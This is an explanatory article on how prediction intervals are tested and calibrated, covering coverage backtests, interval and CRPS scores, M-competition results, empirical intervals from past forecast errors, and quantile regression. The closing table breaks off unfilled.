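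Adamov and colleagues encountered this when they multiplied selected weights in four trained weather models by random factors close to 1, without retraining. Ten days ahead, their ensembles scored 0.04 to 0.13 below the best network trained to produce probabilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 matches a forecast from past climate. But the best part of the network to perturb was not the same in all four models. In one model, the ensemble's spread for the map-wide average was about 1.8 times the typical error when they perturbed one part of the network, and about 0.8 times when they perturbed another.

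Different inputs matter over decades. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) describes how climate researchers vary initial conditions, model formulations and future emissions to estimate how much each contributes to the uncertainty at a given horizon. Nobody can measure future emissions in advance, just as nobody could measure the future supply and demand assumed in Draper's oil forecasts. An interval around the forecast for one scenario leaves out the differences between scenarios, so its stated probability applies only if that scenario comes true.

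## How is the shortfall measured, and how large is it?

Nobody can add up all these errors for a real series, because that would require knowing the true model. But a forecaster can measure their combined effect by making intervals for past dates and counting how many outcomes fell inside. Forecasters call this backtesting:

1. Choose a past date as the forecast origin and hide all later data.
2. Choose and fit the model from scratch, then make an interval for each horizon.
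3. Record which outcomes fell inside their intervals.
4. Move the origin forward by one period and repeat.
5. For each horizon, divide the number of outcomes inside by the number of forecasts.

Step 2 has to include the search for a model and the forecasts of any inputs, or the test will leave out the errors they cause. Step 5 needs a separate count for each horizon because, in an average, intervals that are too wide at one horizon can offset intervals that are too narrow at another. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020), in *Card forecasts for M4*, found that standard intervals for yearly series were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead.

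Few forecasts can be checked at long horizons. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts* (2025) uses a 20-year test period, which allows 20 forecasts one year ahead but only one 20 years ahead. It counts each age separately, which gives more outcomes, but at the longest horizon they all come from the same year, so a single epidemic could push many of them outside their intervals.

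### How little 20 outcomes can show

Suppose each outcome misses its interval with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of exactly k misses in n forecasts is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For 20 forecasts, this gives:

| True coverage | No misses | One miss | Four or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 38% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 12% | 27% | 13% |
| 80% | 1% | 6% | 59% |

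One miss in 20 forecasts is weak evidence that coverage is 95% rather than 90%, because it is only 1.4 times as likely at 95%. A forecaster who rejects intervals after four or more misses in 20 will rarely reject intervals with 95% coverage, but will fail to reject those with 80% coverage 41% of the time. The standard error of measured coverage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true coverage and n is the number of independent forecasts. For 95% coverage and 20 forecasts, it is 4.9 percentage points. Reducing it to one point requires 475 forecasts.

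Forecasts from successive origins are correlated if they overlap. Two ten-year forecasts made a year apart share nine years of shocks. For a random walk with a known drift, 20 such forecasts from consecutive years measure the coverage of a 95% interval about as precisely as five independent forecasts would. The standard error is therefore about 10 percentage points, twice what it would be with 20 independent forecasts. Keeping only origins ten years apart removes the overlap but leaves just two forecasts. It is better to keep all 20 and calculate a standard error that allows for correlation between forecasts made less than ten years apart, though such a short record gives only a rough estimate of that correlation.

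Researchers therefore usually pool many series. Series from the same years may share a recession, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent outcomes, but still far more than 20 forecasts of one series.

### Scoring width and coverage together

Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. A forecaster could get about 95% coverage by making 19 out of 20 intervals run from minus infinity to infinity and the other so narrow that it almost always misses. The R package in *conformalForecast* (2026) calculates average width as well as coverage. It can track both over a moving window, which helps users notice intervals that don't adjust to calm and volatile periods.

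The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, and an outcome y, the formula in R-bloggers' *How confident are you?* (2019) amounts to

$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1(y<l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1(y>u)$$

for each forecast. The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. In the Dow Jones example, the 95% interval ran from 3787 to 3873, a width of 86. If the index had ended at 3880, it would have been 7 points above the interval. The penalty is 40 times that distance, or 280, and the score is 366. An interval from 3770 to 3890 would have scored only 120. If the index had ended at 3830, the narrower interval would have scored better, with 86 against 120.

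The factor 2/α makes the true 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles the best ends for a 95% interval. Raising the upper end by one point always adds 1 to the score for width, and reduces the penalty by 40 whenever the outcome is above the interval. This lowers the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome exceeds 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same argument applies to the lower end. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) recommends the score for this reason.

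If the outcomes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the correct 95% interval has an average score of 4.7. An interval twice as wide averages 7.8, and an interval half as wide averages 8.9.

The interval score judges only two percentiles. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole predictive distribution. If F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than x, then

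$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[F(x)-\mathbf 1(y\le x)\big]^2\,dx.$$

The CRPS compares the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below a threshold x with 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't, and adds up the squared differences over all possible thresholds. It is in the same units as the data, and for a point forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error. However, it is a weak test of the tails. When outcomes are Gaussian, halving the correct standard deviation raises the average CRPS by only 8%, but the average 95% interval score by 90%.

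Forecasters use the probability integral transform (PIT) to check whether a distribution is too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place, which a poor score doesn't show. The PIT is F(y), the forecast probability of a value no greater than the actual outcome y. If the forecast consists of simulated draws, the PIT is the share of draws at or below the outcome. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution.

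When the forecast distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes land in the tails and a histogram of the PIT values is U-shaped. If the forecast standard deviation is half the correct value, 26% of Gaussian outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution and 26% in the highest, but only about 5% in each of the two middle tenths. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and forecasts that are consistently too low produce a cluster of values near 1. Pooling series whose forecasts are too high with series whose forecasts are too low can also produce a U shape, so it helps to plot groups of series separately.

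### The M-Competition

Makridakis and colleagues found that in the first M-Competition, outcomes fell outside the prediction intervals too often for the great majority of series and methods. This was true at most horizons, not just one step ahead.

*A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts* (Gardner, 1988) reports coverage at each horizon for the same 1,001 series. Gardner held out the last six years of each yearly series, eight quarters of each quarterly series and 18 months of each monthly series, and forecast them with exponential smoothing that let any trend level off. To set Gaussian intervals, Gardner ran the fitted model through the past data and measured the error variance separately at each horizon, rather than assuming a formula for how errors grow.

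| Periods ahead | Series included | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | All | 76% | 82% |
| 6 | All | 66% | 72% |
| 7 | Quarterly and monthly | 72% | 77% |
| 12 | Monthly | 73% | 77% |
| 18 | Monthly | 70% | 74% |
| All horizons | All | 73% | 78% |

Coverage jumps between six and seven periods ahead because the yearly series drop out. In a sample of 111 series, the 95% intervals covered 63% of outcomes for yearly data, 72% for quarterly data and 80% for monthly data. The yearly series were short, averaging about 20 observations for fitting, and their six-period forecasts reached six years ahead, compared with six months for the monthly series.

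A forecaster would get intervals this narrow by using the right Gaussian formula with a standard deviation too small by a factor of about 1.6. Gardner measured the variance at each horizon, but the intervals were still too narrow because he used data that the model had already been fitted to. Many series also changed direction after the forecast origin.

Gardner obtained 96% coverage by replacing the multiplier of 1.96 with 4.47, which made the intervals 2.3 times as wide. The 4.47 comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any distribution with a finite variance can produce large deviations. For Gaussian errors with a known variance, it gives intervals that are far too wide. It worked here largely because the extra width happened to offset the increase in errors after the fitting period, and Gardner warns that it may not do as well on other data.

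### Automatic models

The coverage of 71% to 87% that Hyndman quotes for nominal 95% intervals comes from work on automatic exponential smoothing. In *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*, Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2000) matched each method in a large family to a statistical model, so that software could choose a method for each series and calculate intervals from the matching model. They applied this to the M-Competition and to its successor M3, which has 3,003 series. Hyndman's post on R-bloggers explains that they measured coverage on data held back from fitting. If the errors were Gaussian and unbiased, the intervals would have needed to be between 1.3 and 1.9 times as wide to reach 95% coverage.

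Peter Ellis found a smaller shortfall on the M3 series in *Forecast Combination* (freerangestats.info, 2016). Ellis tested automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA models, which combine autoregression, differencing and the effects of past shocks. A third method took the widest range spanned by the intervals from both. Ellis calculated each set of intervals from formulas and again by simulation with resampled residuals.

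| Method | 80% intervals, formula | 80% intervals, simulated | 95% intervals, formula | 95% intervals, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 75% | 72% | 90% | 88% |
| ARIMA | 74% | 70% | 88% | 86% |
| Widest range of both | 83% | 80% | 94% | 92% |

If the 3,003 series were independent, the standard error of coverage would be about half a percentage point or less, so chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall of five to seven points. Simulation made coverage slightly worse for every method. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) likewise finds that simulated intervals from exponential smoothing and ARIMA are even narrower than those from formulas. The paper's Bayesian models usually did better, but for yearly series 2.8% of outcomes were still above the forecast 99th percentile, nearly three times the expected 1%.

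In a few of Ellis's series, every outcome fell outside its interval. Intervals can therefore cover 90% of outcomes overall and still miss every outcome in some series.

Ellis also noticed that coverage was higher for series with longer forecast periods, and suggested that as the horizon grows, random error, which the intervals include, starts to outweigh the error from a wrong model. But the chart shows one average per series, taken over its whole test period. Monthly series have the longest test periods and yearly series the shortest, so the pattern may reflect the type of data rather than the horizon.

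A simulation by Ellis on Free Range Stats reports coverage separately by horizon and finds the opposite pattern. Ellis generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from one ARIMA model and held back the last ten observations of each. When the software was given the number of terms of each kind in the model, coverage was only just below the nominal level. When it had to choose those numbers from the data, coverage was noticeably lower and fell as the horizon grew. The extra shortfall came only from this choice, because the process never changed and always belonged to the family of models the software was searching.

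### The M4 competition

The M4 competition of 2018 had 100,000 series. It was the first M competition to evaluate prediction intervals (Petropoulos and Makridakis, 2020, *The M4 competition*). Forecast horizons ranged from six years for yearly data to 48 hours for hourly data. The organisers ranked the 95% intervals by a scaled interval score, which is divided by the typical size of past changes so that scores can be averaged across series in different units. They also published the gap between each method's coverage and 95% (University of Nicosia, *M4 competition*).

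*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that the two entries with the most accurate point forecasts also had "an amazing success" with their 95% intervals. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, every earlier method the organisers knew of had considerably underestimated uncertainty. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from many series at once. The runner-up built its intervals much more simply, by averaging the upper and lower bounds from three basic forecasting methods.

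Doornik and colleagues came third for intervals. To correct the shortfall they had seen in yearly data, they made their standard error grow faster with the horizon. The standard error at six years was 2.4 to 4.7 times as large as at one year, depending on how long shocks lasted in the series. The √h rule would give 2.4 for every series.

*Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019) reports that the organisers' own exponential smoothing model with Gaussian errors ranked fourth on the interval score. That rank doesn't prove that the model's coverage was right, but it suggests that the Gaussian assumption was not the main weakness of the entries below it.

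### Intervals that were adequate or too wide

Some standard prediction intervals have reached their nominal coverage. *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* (Ellis, 2016) compared coverage across the first M-Competition, M3 and 1,311 tourism series. Exponential smoothing intervals met or exceeded their nominal coverage for all the seasonal tourism data, but only for monthly data in M3 and never in the first M-Competition. Taking the widest range from two models made the 80% intervals too wide for seasonal data in M3 and tourism. For non-seasonal data, even this widest range was too narrow in all three collections.

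*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) benchmarked ordinary parametric intervals against seven conformal methods, which set interval width from past errors. The parametric intervals met their 90% coverage target, but three of the conformal methods did not.

Prediction intervals from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters can be much wider than necessary, although Chatfield expected intervals based on human judgment to be too narrow. Forecasters in the survey assign probabilities to ranges of future inflation and growth. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) compares the 80% intervals derived from these probabilities with intervals based on past forecast errors. For inflation, the survey's intervals were about 75% wider on average, even though most of the error-based methods already covered close to 80% of outcomes.

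### What the results imply for constant noise

In most of these tests, the width of the intervals could change with the horizon. Gardner measured the variance separately at each step, and the exponential smoothing and ARIMA formulas include accumulated shocks. None of the studies tested intervals with constant noise. Such intervals should do worse on trending series than the ones tested, but this is an inference.

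In Gardner's figures, the 95% intervals covered 72% of outcomes six periods ahead. If their width had grown with the square root of the horizon, as for a random walk, intervals built from noise of the same size at every horizon would have been less than half as wide at six periods and would have covered roughly 34% of outcomes, assuming Gaussian errors. The gap would probably be larger in energy or macroeconomic projections that run for decades, since the yearly forecasts in these contests stop at six years.

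## Can past forecast errors set the right width?

The Gaussian intervals that Gardner tested had a separate width for each horizon but still missed too often, partly because he measured the errors on the same data he had used to fit the model. Williams and Goodman had published a way to avoid this in 1971. They took the width from the errors a model would have made at past dates if the forecaster had known only the data up to each date:

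1. Fit the model to the early part of the series and make a forecast for each horizon.
2. Compare those forecasts with the later outcomes, and keep a separate list of errors for each horizon.
3. Add the next observation, refit the model and forecast again.
4. Repeat until the data run out.
5. Make the new forecast and add the low and high percentiles of each horizon's errors to it.

The result is an empirical prediction interval. Suppose the errors five years ahead (outcome minus forecast) have a 10th percentile of −8 and a 90th percentile of 14. A new forecast of 100 then has an 80% interval from 92 to 114. It extends further upwards because past forecasts tended to be too low. A forecaster with few errors can assume a Gaussian shape instead and use

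$$f+m\pm1.28\,s,$$

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the past errors at that horizon.

Gardner wrote in 1988 that the procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have used it since 1971. Computers have removed that obstacle, but the procedure still needs a long record.

### What past errors include

A past forecast error combines every mistake behind the forecast, so the forecaster doesn't have to identify or measure each one. Lee and Scholtes show this for a series that varies independently around a fixed mean. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, the forecasts are too high by 1 on average, and estimation error makes them vary with a variance of 0.25. The forecast errors then have a mean of −1 and a variance of 1.25. A 95% interval based only on the noise would cover 80% of outcomes. An interval built from enough past errors would be centered 1 lower, be 12% wider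 and cover 95%.

Past forecast errors can set the right width only if the forecaster made those forecasts in the same way as the new one, including choosing the model and forecasting any inputs. Forecasts published at the time used only what the forecaster knew then, and their errors also include the effects of human judgment. But the publisher may have changed its methods since.

### Correct coverage from a wrong model

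Lee and Scholtes proved that empirical intervals can have the right coverage in the long run even if the model is wrong. They make two main assumptions. First, the series must be stationary, meaning its statistical properties stay the same over time, and it must be possible to learn those properties from a long enough record. Second, the model must use a window of fixed length, such as the latest 30 observations, for every forecast.

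Under these assumptions, every forecast applies the same rule to the same number of observations. The errors are therefore stationary too, and as the record grows, the share of past errors below any given value approaches the probability that the next error will be below it. This holds even if the model is wrong. It also holds for forecasts based on judgment, if the forecaster's way of judging doesn't change.

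The fixed window matters because parameter error shrinks as a model gets more data. For a random walk with drift, the error variance ten years ahead is 20σ² if forecasters estimate the drift from 10 yearly changes and 12σ² if they use 50. Williams and Goodman's version adds an observation at each step, so it mixes large early errors with smaller recent ones. If nothing else changes, this makes the interval too wide for the latest forecast. A fixed window avoids this but discards old data that could have improved the forecast.

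Few economic series are stationary, so Lee and Scholtes advise forecasters to remove trends and seasonal patterns first, for example by working with changes instead of levels. The argument also covers the wandering drift from the earlier example, because forecast errors from a fixed 25-year window depend only on recent shocks and drift changes, which makes them stationary. With a long enough record, a forecaster who believed the drift was constant could still find that the variance 20 years ahead is 96. But a century of yearly changes would give only 56 errors at that horizon, from fewer than four separate 20-year periods.

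### How well it works with 120 observations

Lee and Scholtes simulated series of 120 observations and made 80% intervals with a 30-observation window. They compared intervals from each model's variance formula with empirical intervals, which are based on past forecast errors. The table shows the coverage of both types, using the Gaussian version of the empirical interval.

| True process | Model used | Formula, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Past errors, 1 step | Past errors, 10 steps |
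|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a mean | Random walk | 80% | 92% | 80% | 77% |
| Random walk | Returns to a mean | 78% | 67% | 79% | 73% |
| Returns to a mean | Right form, but forecasts too high by one standard deviation of the shocks | 59% | 69% | 79% | 75% |
| Depends on the last three values | Depends on the last value only | 78% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Past errors helped most when the forecaster was wrong about whether the series returned to a mean, or when the forecasts were biased. In the last row, the wrong model did little harm, so there was little to correct. Mistakes like the one in the first row are common. A standard statistical test failed to distinguish that process from a random walk in about 70% of the simulated samples.

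Intervals built from past errors still covered less than 80% of outcomes at ten steps ahead. One reason is that the 81 errors at that horizon come from overlapping periods, and the data contain only nine separate ten-step periods. With nine independent errors, a Gaussian interval with an estimated mean and standard deviation would cover about 74% of outcomes if its nominal coverage were 80%, and about 90% if it were 95%.

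In the simulations, the choice between a Gaussian shape and percentiles of past errors depended on the shocks. With Gaussian shocks, the Gaussian intervals came slightly closer to 80% coverage, because percentiles take more data to estimate. With strongly skewed shocks, the Gaussian intervals covered 87% of outcomes one step ahead in a mean-reverting series, while the percentile intervals covered 78%.

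Lee and Scholtes then forecast nine monthly exchange rates against the dollar, adjusted for inflation, up to ten months ahead. Economists have long disagreed about whether these rates return to a stable level or follow a random walk. Coverage of the formula intervals varied between countries and depended heavily on which behavior the model assumed, while coverage of the empirical intervals was similar under both assumptions. The Gaussian and percentile versions also performed alike, so the normal distribution was not the main problem. For Canada, though, nominal 95% intervals built from past errors covered only 90% or 91% of outcomes one month ahead, little better than the 89% from the formula.

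Lee and Scholtes conclude that the method is fairly robust up to ten steps ahead with more than 120 observations. That means more than ten years of monthly data for a ten-month forecast, or more than 120 years of yearly data for a ten-year forecast.

### Thirty years of US energy forecasts

Long-range forecasters rarely have that much data. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested the method on a much shorter record, the Annual Energy Outlook of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Each outlook projects energy prices, production and use decades ahead. It has a main projection, called the reference case, and several alternative scenarios, but no probabilities. In 1994, Shlyakhter and colleagues had built probability distributions from the outlooks' past errors but had not checked their calibration, according to Kaack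 and colleagues.

For 18 quantities, Kaack and colleagues used data from 1985 to 2002 to set up four kinds of distribution around the reference case, then tested them on the outlooks published from 2003 to 2014. They left out 2009, when the EIA revised its reference case without updating the scenarios. They scored each distribution with the CRPS, which measures calibration and sharpness together, and averaged the scores over horizons of two to nine years, counted from the year before publication.

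| Distribution around the reference case | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Gaussian centred on the forecast, with the standard deviation of past errors at that horizon | 9 |
| Past errors, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Gaussian centred on the forecast, with the standard deviation of the quantity's own past changes over the same number of years | 3 |
| Past errors as they were, including any bias | 2 |

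The Gaussian whose width was set from past errors came first or second for 14 of the 18 quantities, but its lead was often tiny. For natural gas consumption, it beat the runner-up by 0.2%, and leaving out the 2015 outcomes would have reversed the order. The evidence therefore supports using some measure of past variation much more strongly than it supports any one of the four methods.

All the methods except the uncorrected past errors did clearly better than the EIA's own scenarios for nearly every quantity. On average, only 14% of outcomes fell between the lowest and highest scenario. The EIA never said that the scenarios would contain a particular share of outcomes, and most of them change only one or a few assumptions at a time. Kaack and colleagues therefore also tried a more generous reading, treating the distance to the furthest scenario as one standard deviation of a Gaussian. The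 best method based on past data still did significantly better for every quantity except petroleum consumption. The significance tests assume that the outlooks are independent, which overstates the evidence because there were only 11 and their forecast periods overlapped.

Correcting for past bias usually made the forecasts worse. The uncorrected reference case was more accurate for 16 quantities, the exceptions being coal production and residential energy use. The EIA's errors tended to run in one direction for years and then reverse. Its coal price forecasts, for example, were first too high and then too low, so a correction based on the first period would have moved later forecasts further from the outcomes. Lee and Scholtes's correction worked in their simulations because the bias there was constant.

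### Why the horizon matters

The size of the errors matters more than the exact shape of their distribution. Kaack and colleagues list the standard deviation of the EIA's errors at each horizon, using outlooks from 1982 to 2016. The last two columns of the table apply these figures to nominal 95% intervals ten years ahead, assuming Gaussian errors with a mean of zero. One column keeps the noise at its one-year size, and the other multiplies it by √10.

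| Quantity | Error s.d., 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | Coverage at 10 years, same noise | Coverage at 10 years, noise times √10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential energy use | 4.2% | 4.8% | 7.4% | 73% | over 99% |
| Oil production | 5.0% | 13.6% | 14.4% | 50% | 97% |
| Natural gas price (log scale) | 22% | 61% | 79% | 41% | 91% |
| Electricity sales | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 29% | 75% |
| Coal price (log scale) | 7.6% | 30% | 59% | 20% | 58% |

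No single rule for how errors grow would have suited all five. The √h rule is nearly right for oil production, far too wide for residential energy use and far too narrow for coal prices. The procedure for adding Gaussian noise to a ten-year forecast of electricity sales is the same whether the standard deviation is 1.5% or 8%, but the 8% can give a reasonable interval because it comes from real errors at that horizon.

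Price intervals based on past forecast errors are very wide. The 95% interval for natural gas prices ten years ahead runs from about a fifth of the forecast to nearly five times it. Kaack and colleagues recommend that the EIA and other energy forecasters publish the standard deviations of their past errors so that users can make such intervals themselves.

Assuming a Gaussian shape also helps when there are few errors, because the forecaster then has to estimate only one number. For forecasts twelve years ahead, even the full record contains just 19 errors, and the range from the smallest to the largest would contain the next error only 90% of the time, even if conditions never changed. The forecaster cannot get a 95% interval from those errors without assuming something about the tails.

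Kaack and colleagues point out that energy markets, regulations and the EIA's models all changed over the period, so the errors were probably not stationary, in which case Lee and Scholtes's proof doesn't apply. The CRPS is a weak test of the tails, so a good score doesn't show that a 95% interval contains 95% of outcomes.

Over shorter horizons, percentiles may work better. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, Agovic (2026) applied the same four methods to 17 quantities in the EIA's monthly forecasts, which look up to 24 months ahead. Distributions made directly from past errors generally beat the Gaussian ones, which understated the chance of extreme price spikes. The 245 monthly reports gave Agovic far more errors, though many of them overlapped. But Agovic describes no separate test period, and scoring distributions on the same errors used to build them favours those that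 fit the errors most closely. The average error in the oil production forecasts also shifted after July 2008, which is a reason to be cautious about correcting bias.

### Letting the width depend on current conditions

An empirical interval has the same width in calm and volatile conditions. Like the fixed-width intervals in the GARCH example, it can therefore have the right coverage on average and still be too narrow just after a shock. Lee and Scholtes call this the method's major limitation.

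*Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models* (Camporeale and Carè, 2020) presents a method for learning how the size of a model's errors depends on its inputs. The method, later named ACCRUE, was designed for models that give a single answer and are too slow to run many times, such as large physics simulations. It leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate neural network on the model's past errors to predict a standard deviation σ(x) for any inputs x. It then puts a Gaussian with that standard deviation around the forecast.

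The network minimises a weighted sum of two scores,

$$\beta\,\overline{\text{CRPS}}+(1-\beta)\,\text{RS}.$$

The first is the average CRPS. The second, the reliability score RS, measures calibration. It divides each error by its predicted standard deviation and compares the results with a standard Gaussian distribution. If C(z) is the share of these standardised errors that are no greater than z, and Φ(z) is the share a standard Gaussian would give, then RS is proportional to

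$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[\Phi(z)-C(z)\right]^2dz.$$

The weight β keeps one score from dominating the other merely because its numbers are larger.

The CRPS alone can reward overfitting. For a single error ε, the CRPS is lowest when σ is about 1.2 times the size of ε. A network flexible enough to achieve this for every training case would make every standardised error either 0.83 or −0.83. All the outcomes would then fall within one standard deviation of the forecast, when only 68% should. RS penalises this pattern, but it isn't enough alone, because many sets of standard deviations give the same score, including some that are large for the wrong cases.

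Camporeale and Carè tested the method on eight standard datasets, such as house prices and concrete strength. For each method, they measured the largest gap between stated and observed probabilities. Adding RS to the CRPS made this gap smaller on all eight datasets. The gap was 3 to 6 percentage points on datasets with more than 8,000 cases, but still 11 to 20 points on the four smallest, which had 308 to 1,030 cases.

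The network also widens the interval where the underlying model is inaccurate, since it learns from total errors. But a Gaussian centred on the forecast cannot represent errors that are usually in one direction. *Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimates for Deterministic Predictions* (Bandy, Camporeale and colleagues, 2026) extends ACCRUE to two lopsided distributions. One joins halves of two Gaussians with different widths, and the other joins two exponential curves, which have heavier tails. The network predicts two parameters for each case, so the skew can also change with the inputs.

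In simulations with 10,000 cases, the predicted 50% and 95% intervals were close to the true ones when the errors had the assumed shape. Bandy and colleagues then generated errors from a gamma distribution, a skewed shape that neither version can match. The 50% intervals were still nearly right, but the 95% intervals tended to be too narrow, probably because the many errors near the middle of the distribution largely determine the fit there, while the assumed shape determines the tails. A forecaster who uses such a method should therefore check the 95% intervals separately.

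Their test on real data used one-hour-ahead temperature forecasts for Denver's airport. The network learned from a year of hourly errors, using humidity, wind speed and air pressure as inputs. Over the next six months, the two versions had an average CRPS of 0.832 and 0.831 degrees, compared with 1.154 for the point forecast alone. But two methods that used only the temperature forecast scored 0.833 and 0.831, so letting the uncertainty depend on the other weather data barely improved the score. The network was also trained on 8,783 errors, whereas the EIA's annual outlooks had produced at most 31 at any one horizon by 2016.

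## What does quantile regression add?

The networks that learn a different error size for each forecast still assume a shape for the error distribution, and their 95% intervals can be too narrow when that shape is wrong. Quantile regression estimates the ends of the interval directly from the data, without assuming a shape.

A conditional quantile is the value that an outcome will fall below with a given probability in given circumstances. If x describes the circumstances, such as the season or the point forecast, the quantile at level τ satisfies

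$$P\big(Y\le q_\tau(x)\mid x\big)=\tau.$$

The quantiles at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9 are therefore the ends of an 80% interval for that x.

Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, started from a simple minimisation problem whose solution is an ordinary percentile of a sample, and extended it to regression. The quantity to minimise is now known as the pinball loss:

$$L_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q)&\text{if }y\ge q\\(1-\tau)\,(q-y)&\text{if }y<q.\end{cases}$$

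At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for an outcome one unit above q and 0.1 for an outcome one unit below it. Suppose a shop sold 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 20, 30 and 62 units on eleven days. The table compares four candidates for q.

| q | Total squared error | Total pinball loss, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (median) | 2,519 | 64.5 |
| 20 (mean) | 2,244 | 52.0 |
| 30 (90th percentile) | 3,344 | 43.0 |
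| 62 (maximum) | 21,648 | 46.2 |

Squared error is lowest at the mean and pinball loss at the 90th percentile. Between 20 and 30, raising q by one unit adds 0.1 to the loss for each of the nine days below it and subtracts 0.9 for each of the two days above, so the loss falls by 0.9. Above 30, ten days add 0.1 each and one day subtracts 0.9, so the loss rises. In general, raising q lowers the loss as long as more than a tenth of the outcomes lie above it. If sales on the best day had been 620 units instead of 62, the mean would be 71 but the 90th percentile would still be 30.

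Quantile regression replaces the single q with a function of x, often a line a + bx, and chooses the coefficients that minimise the total loss separately for each quantile level. With constant Gaussian noise around a fitted line, the quantile lines all have the same slope, and the interval has the same width everywhere and extends equally far above and below the fitted line. Fitting the quantile lines separately removes both restrictions. If x is the point forecast and the fitted lines are 0.9x and 1.4x, the 80% interval is 45 to 70 for a forecast of 50, and 180 to 280 for a forecast of 200.

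### Statnett's comparison of ten methods

Statnett's power-trading data show how much this flexibility can help. Its analysts trained LightGBM, the tree-based method they also used for point forecasts, on pinball loss at the 10% and 90% levels. They compared the resulting 80% intervals with those from resampled errors, conformal prediction and Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value.

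| Method | Coverage | Average width (MW) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training residuals | 74% | 146 | 307 |
| Errors on unseen data | 80% | 175 | 301 |
| Errors from similar forecasts | 78% | 153 | 301 |
| Latest 20 errors | 56% | 148 | 413 |
| Conformal, constant width | 80% | 175 | 300 |
| Conformal, width scaled to predicted error | 78% | 155 | 269 |
| Quantile regression with trees | 80% | 151 | 218 |
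| The same with a conformal correction | 81% | 155 | 218 |
| Bayesian network, Gaussian errors | 80% | 220 | 318 |
| Bayesian network, skewed errors | 76% | 180 | 308 |

The quantile intervals were only 5 megawatts wider on average than those from training residuals, but covered 80% of outcomes instead of 74%. They were wider when the trade was harder to predict. One end was often exactly zero, because the direction of the flow was easier to forecast than its size.

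An interval spanning the cables' whole available capacity would have contained every outcome and scored 304. Constant-width intervals scored hardly better, even with the right coverage. Cutting off the quantile intervals at the capacity limits improved their score slightly, to 214.

The interval score for an 80% interval is ten times the sum of the pinball losses at its two ends, so the trees were trained on the same measure later used to rank them. The interval score is proper, so this doesn't make the ranking unfair, but a different measure might have shown a smaller lead. The Bayesian networks also had worse point forecasts, with an average error of about 67 megawatts against 49 for the trees, so their scores don't measure the quality of their intervals alone.

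Statnett forecast trades that the market would settle minutes later, and it had thousands of test outcomes from 58 days. People who make yearly forecasts have far less data, so the ranking may not hold for them.

### Using the horizon as a predictor

Taylor and Bunn (1999), in *A Quantile Regression Approach to Generating Prediction Intervals*, applied the idea to exponential smoothing. They collected the fitted method's errors on past data at each horizon, then used quantile regression to model the percentiles of those errors as functions of the horizon. The theoretical variance formulas also depend on the horizon, but this approach doesn't require the smoothing method to be optimal or the errors to be Gaussian. They reported encouraging results on simulated and real series.

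Pooling the horizons helps when data are scarce, because the errors at two and four steps ahead help to set the width at three. But it makes the result depend on the curve. Taylor and Bunn used a quadratic, which can turn over. Suppose that errors up to ten steps ahead give a 90th percentile of

$$2+3h-0.1h^2.$$

This rises throughout the range of the data, from 4.9 at one step to 22 at ten. It peaks at 15 steps, and by 30 it has fallen to 2, so the upper part of the interval would be narrower at 30 steps than at one. R-bloggers' *“smooth” package for R. Common ground. Part I. Prediction intervals* (2017) describes software that uses a power curve instead,

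$$a_0h^{a_1},$$

which has no turning point. An exponent of 0.5 gives the √h rule, and an exponent of 1 gives the growth that an error in the drift would cause.

Lee and Scholtes object that the method still uses fitting errors instead of out-of-sample errors. A forecaster can avoid this problem by running the same regression on the errors of past out-of-sample forecasts.

### Averaging several point forecasts

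Quantile regression averaging uses point forecasts from several models as the predictors. With forecasts f₁ to f_m, the quantile is

$$q_\tau=\beta_0+\beta_1f_1+\dots+\beta_mf_m,$$

with a separate set of weights for each τ. Unlike the spread between models, this method compares the forecasts with actual outcomes, so a shared error in the fitting data widens the interval or moves it.

*Recent advances in electricity price forecasting (EPF)* (Weron, 2017) describes a test on hourly Nordic electricity prices. The researchers fitted six models to seven months of data, used the next four weeks to estimate the quantile weights, and tested day-ahead intervals over the following 26 weeks.

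| | Autoregression | More flexible autoregression | Quantile regression averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
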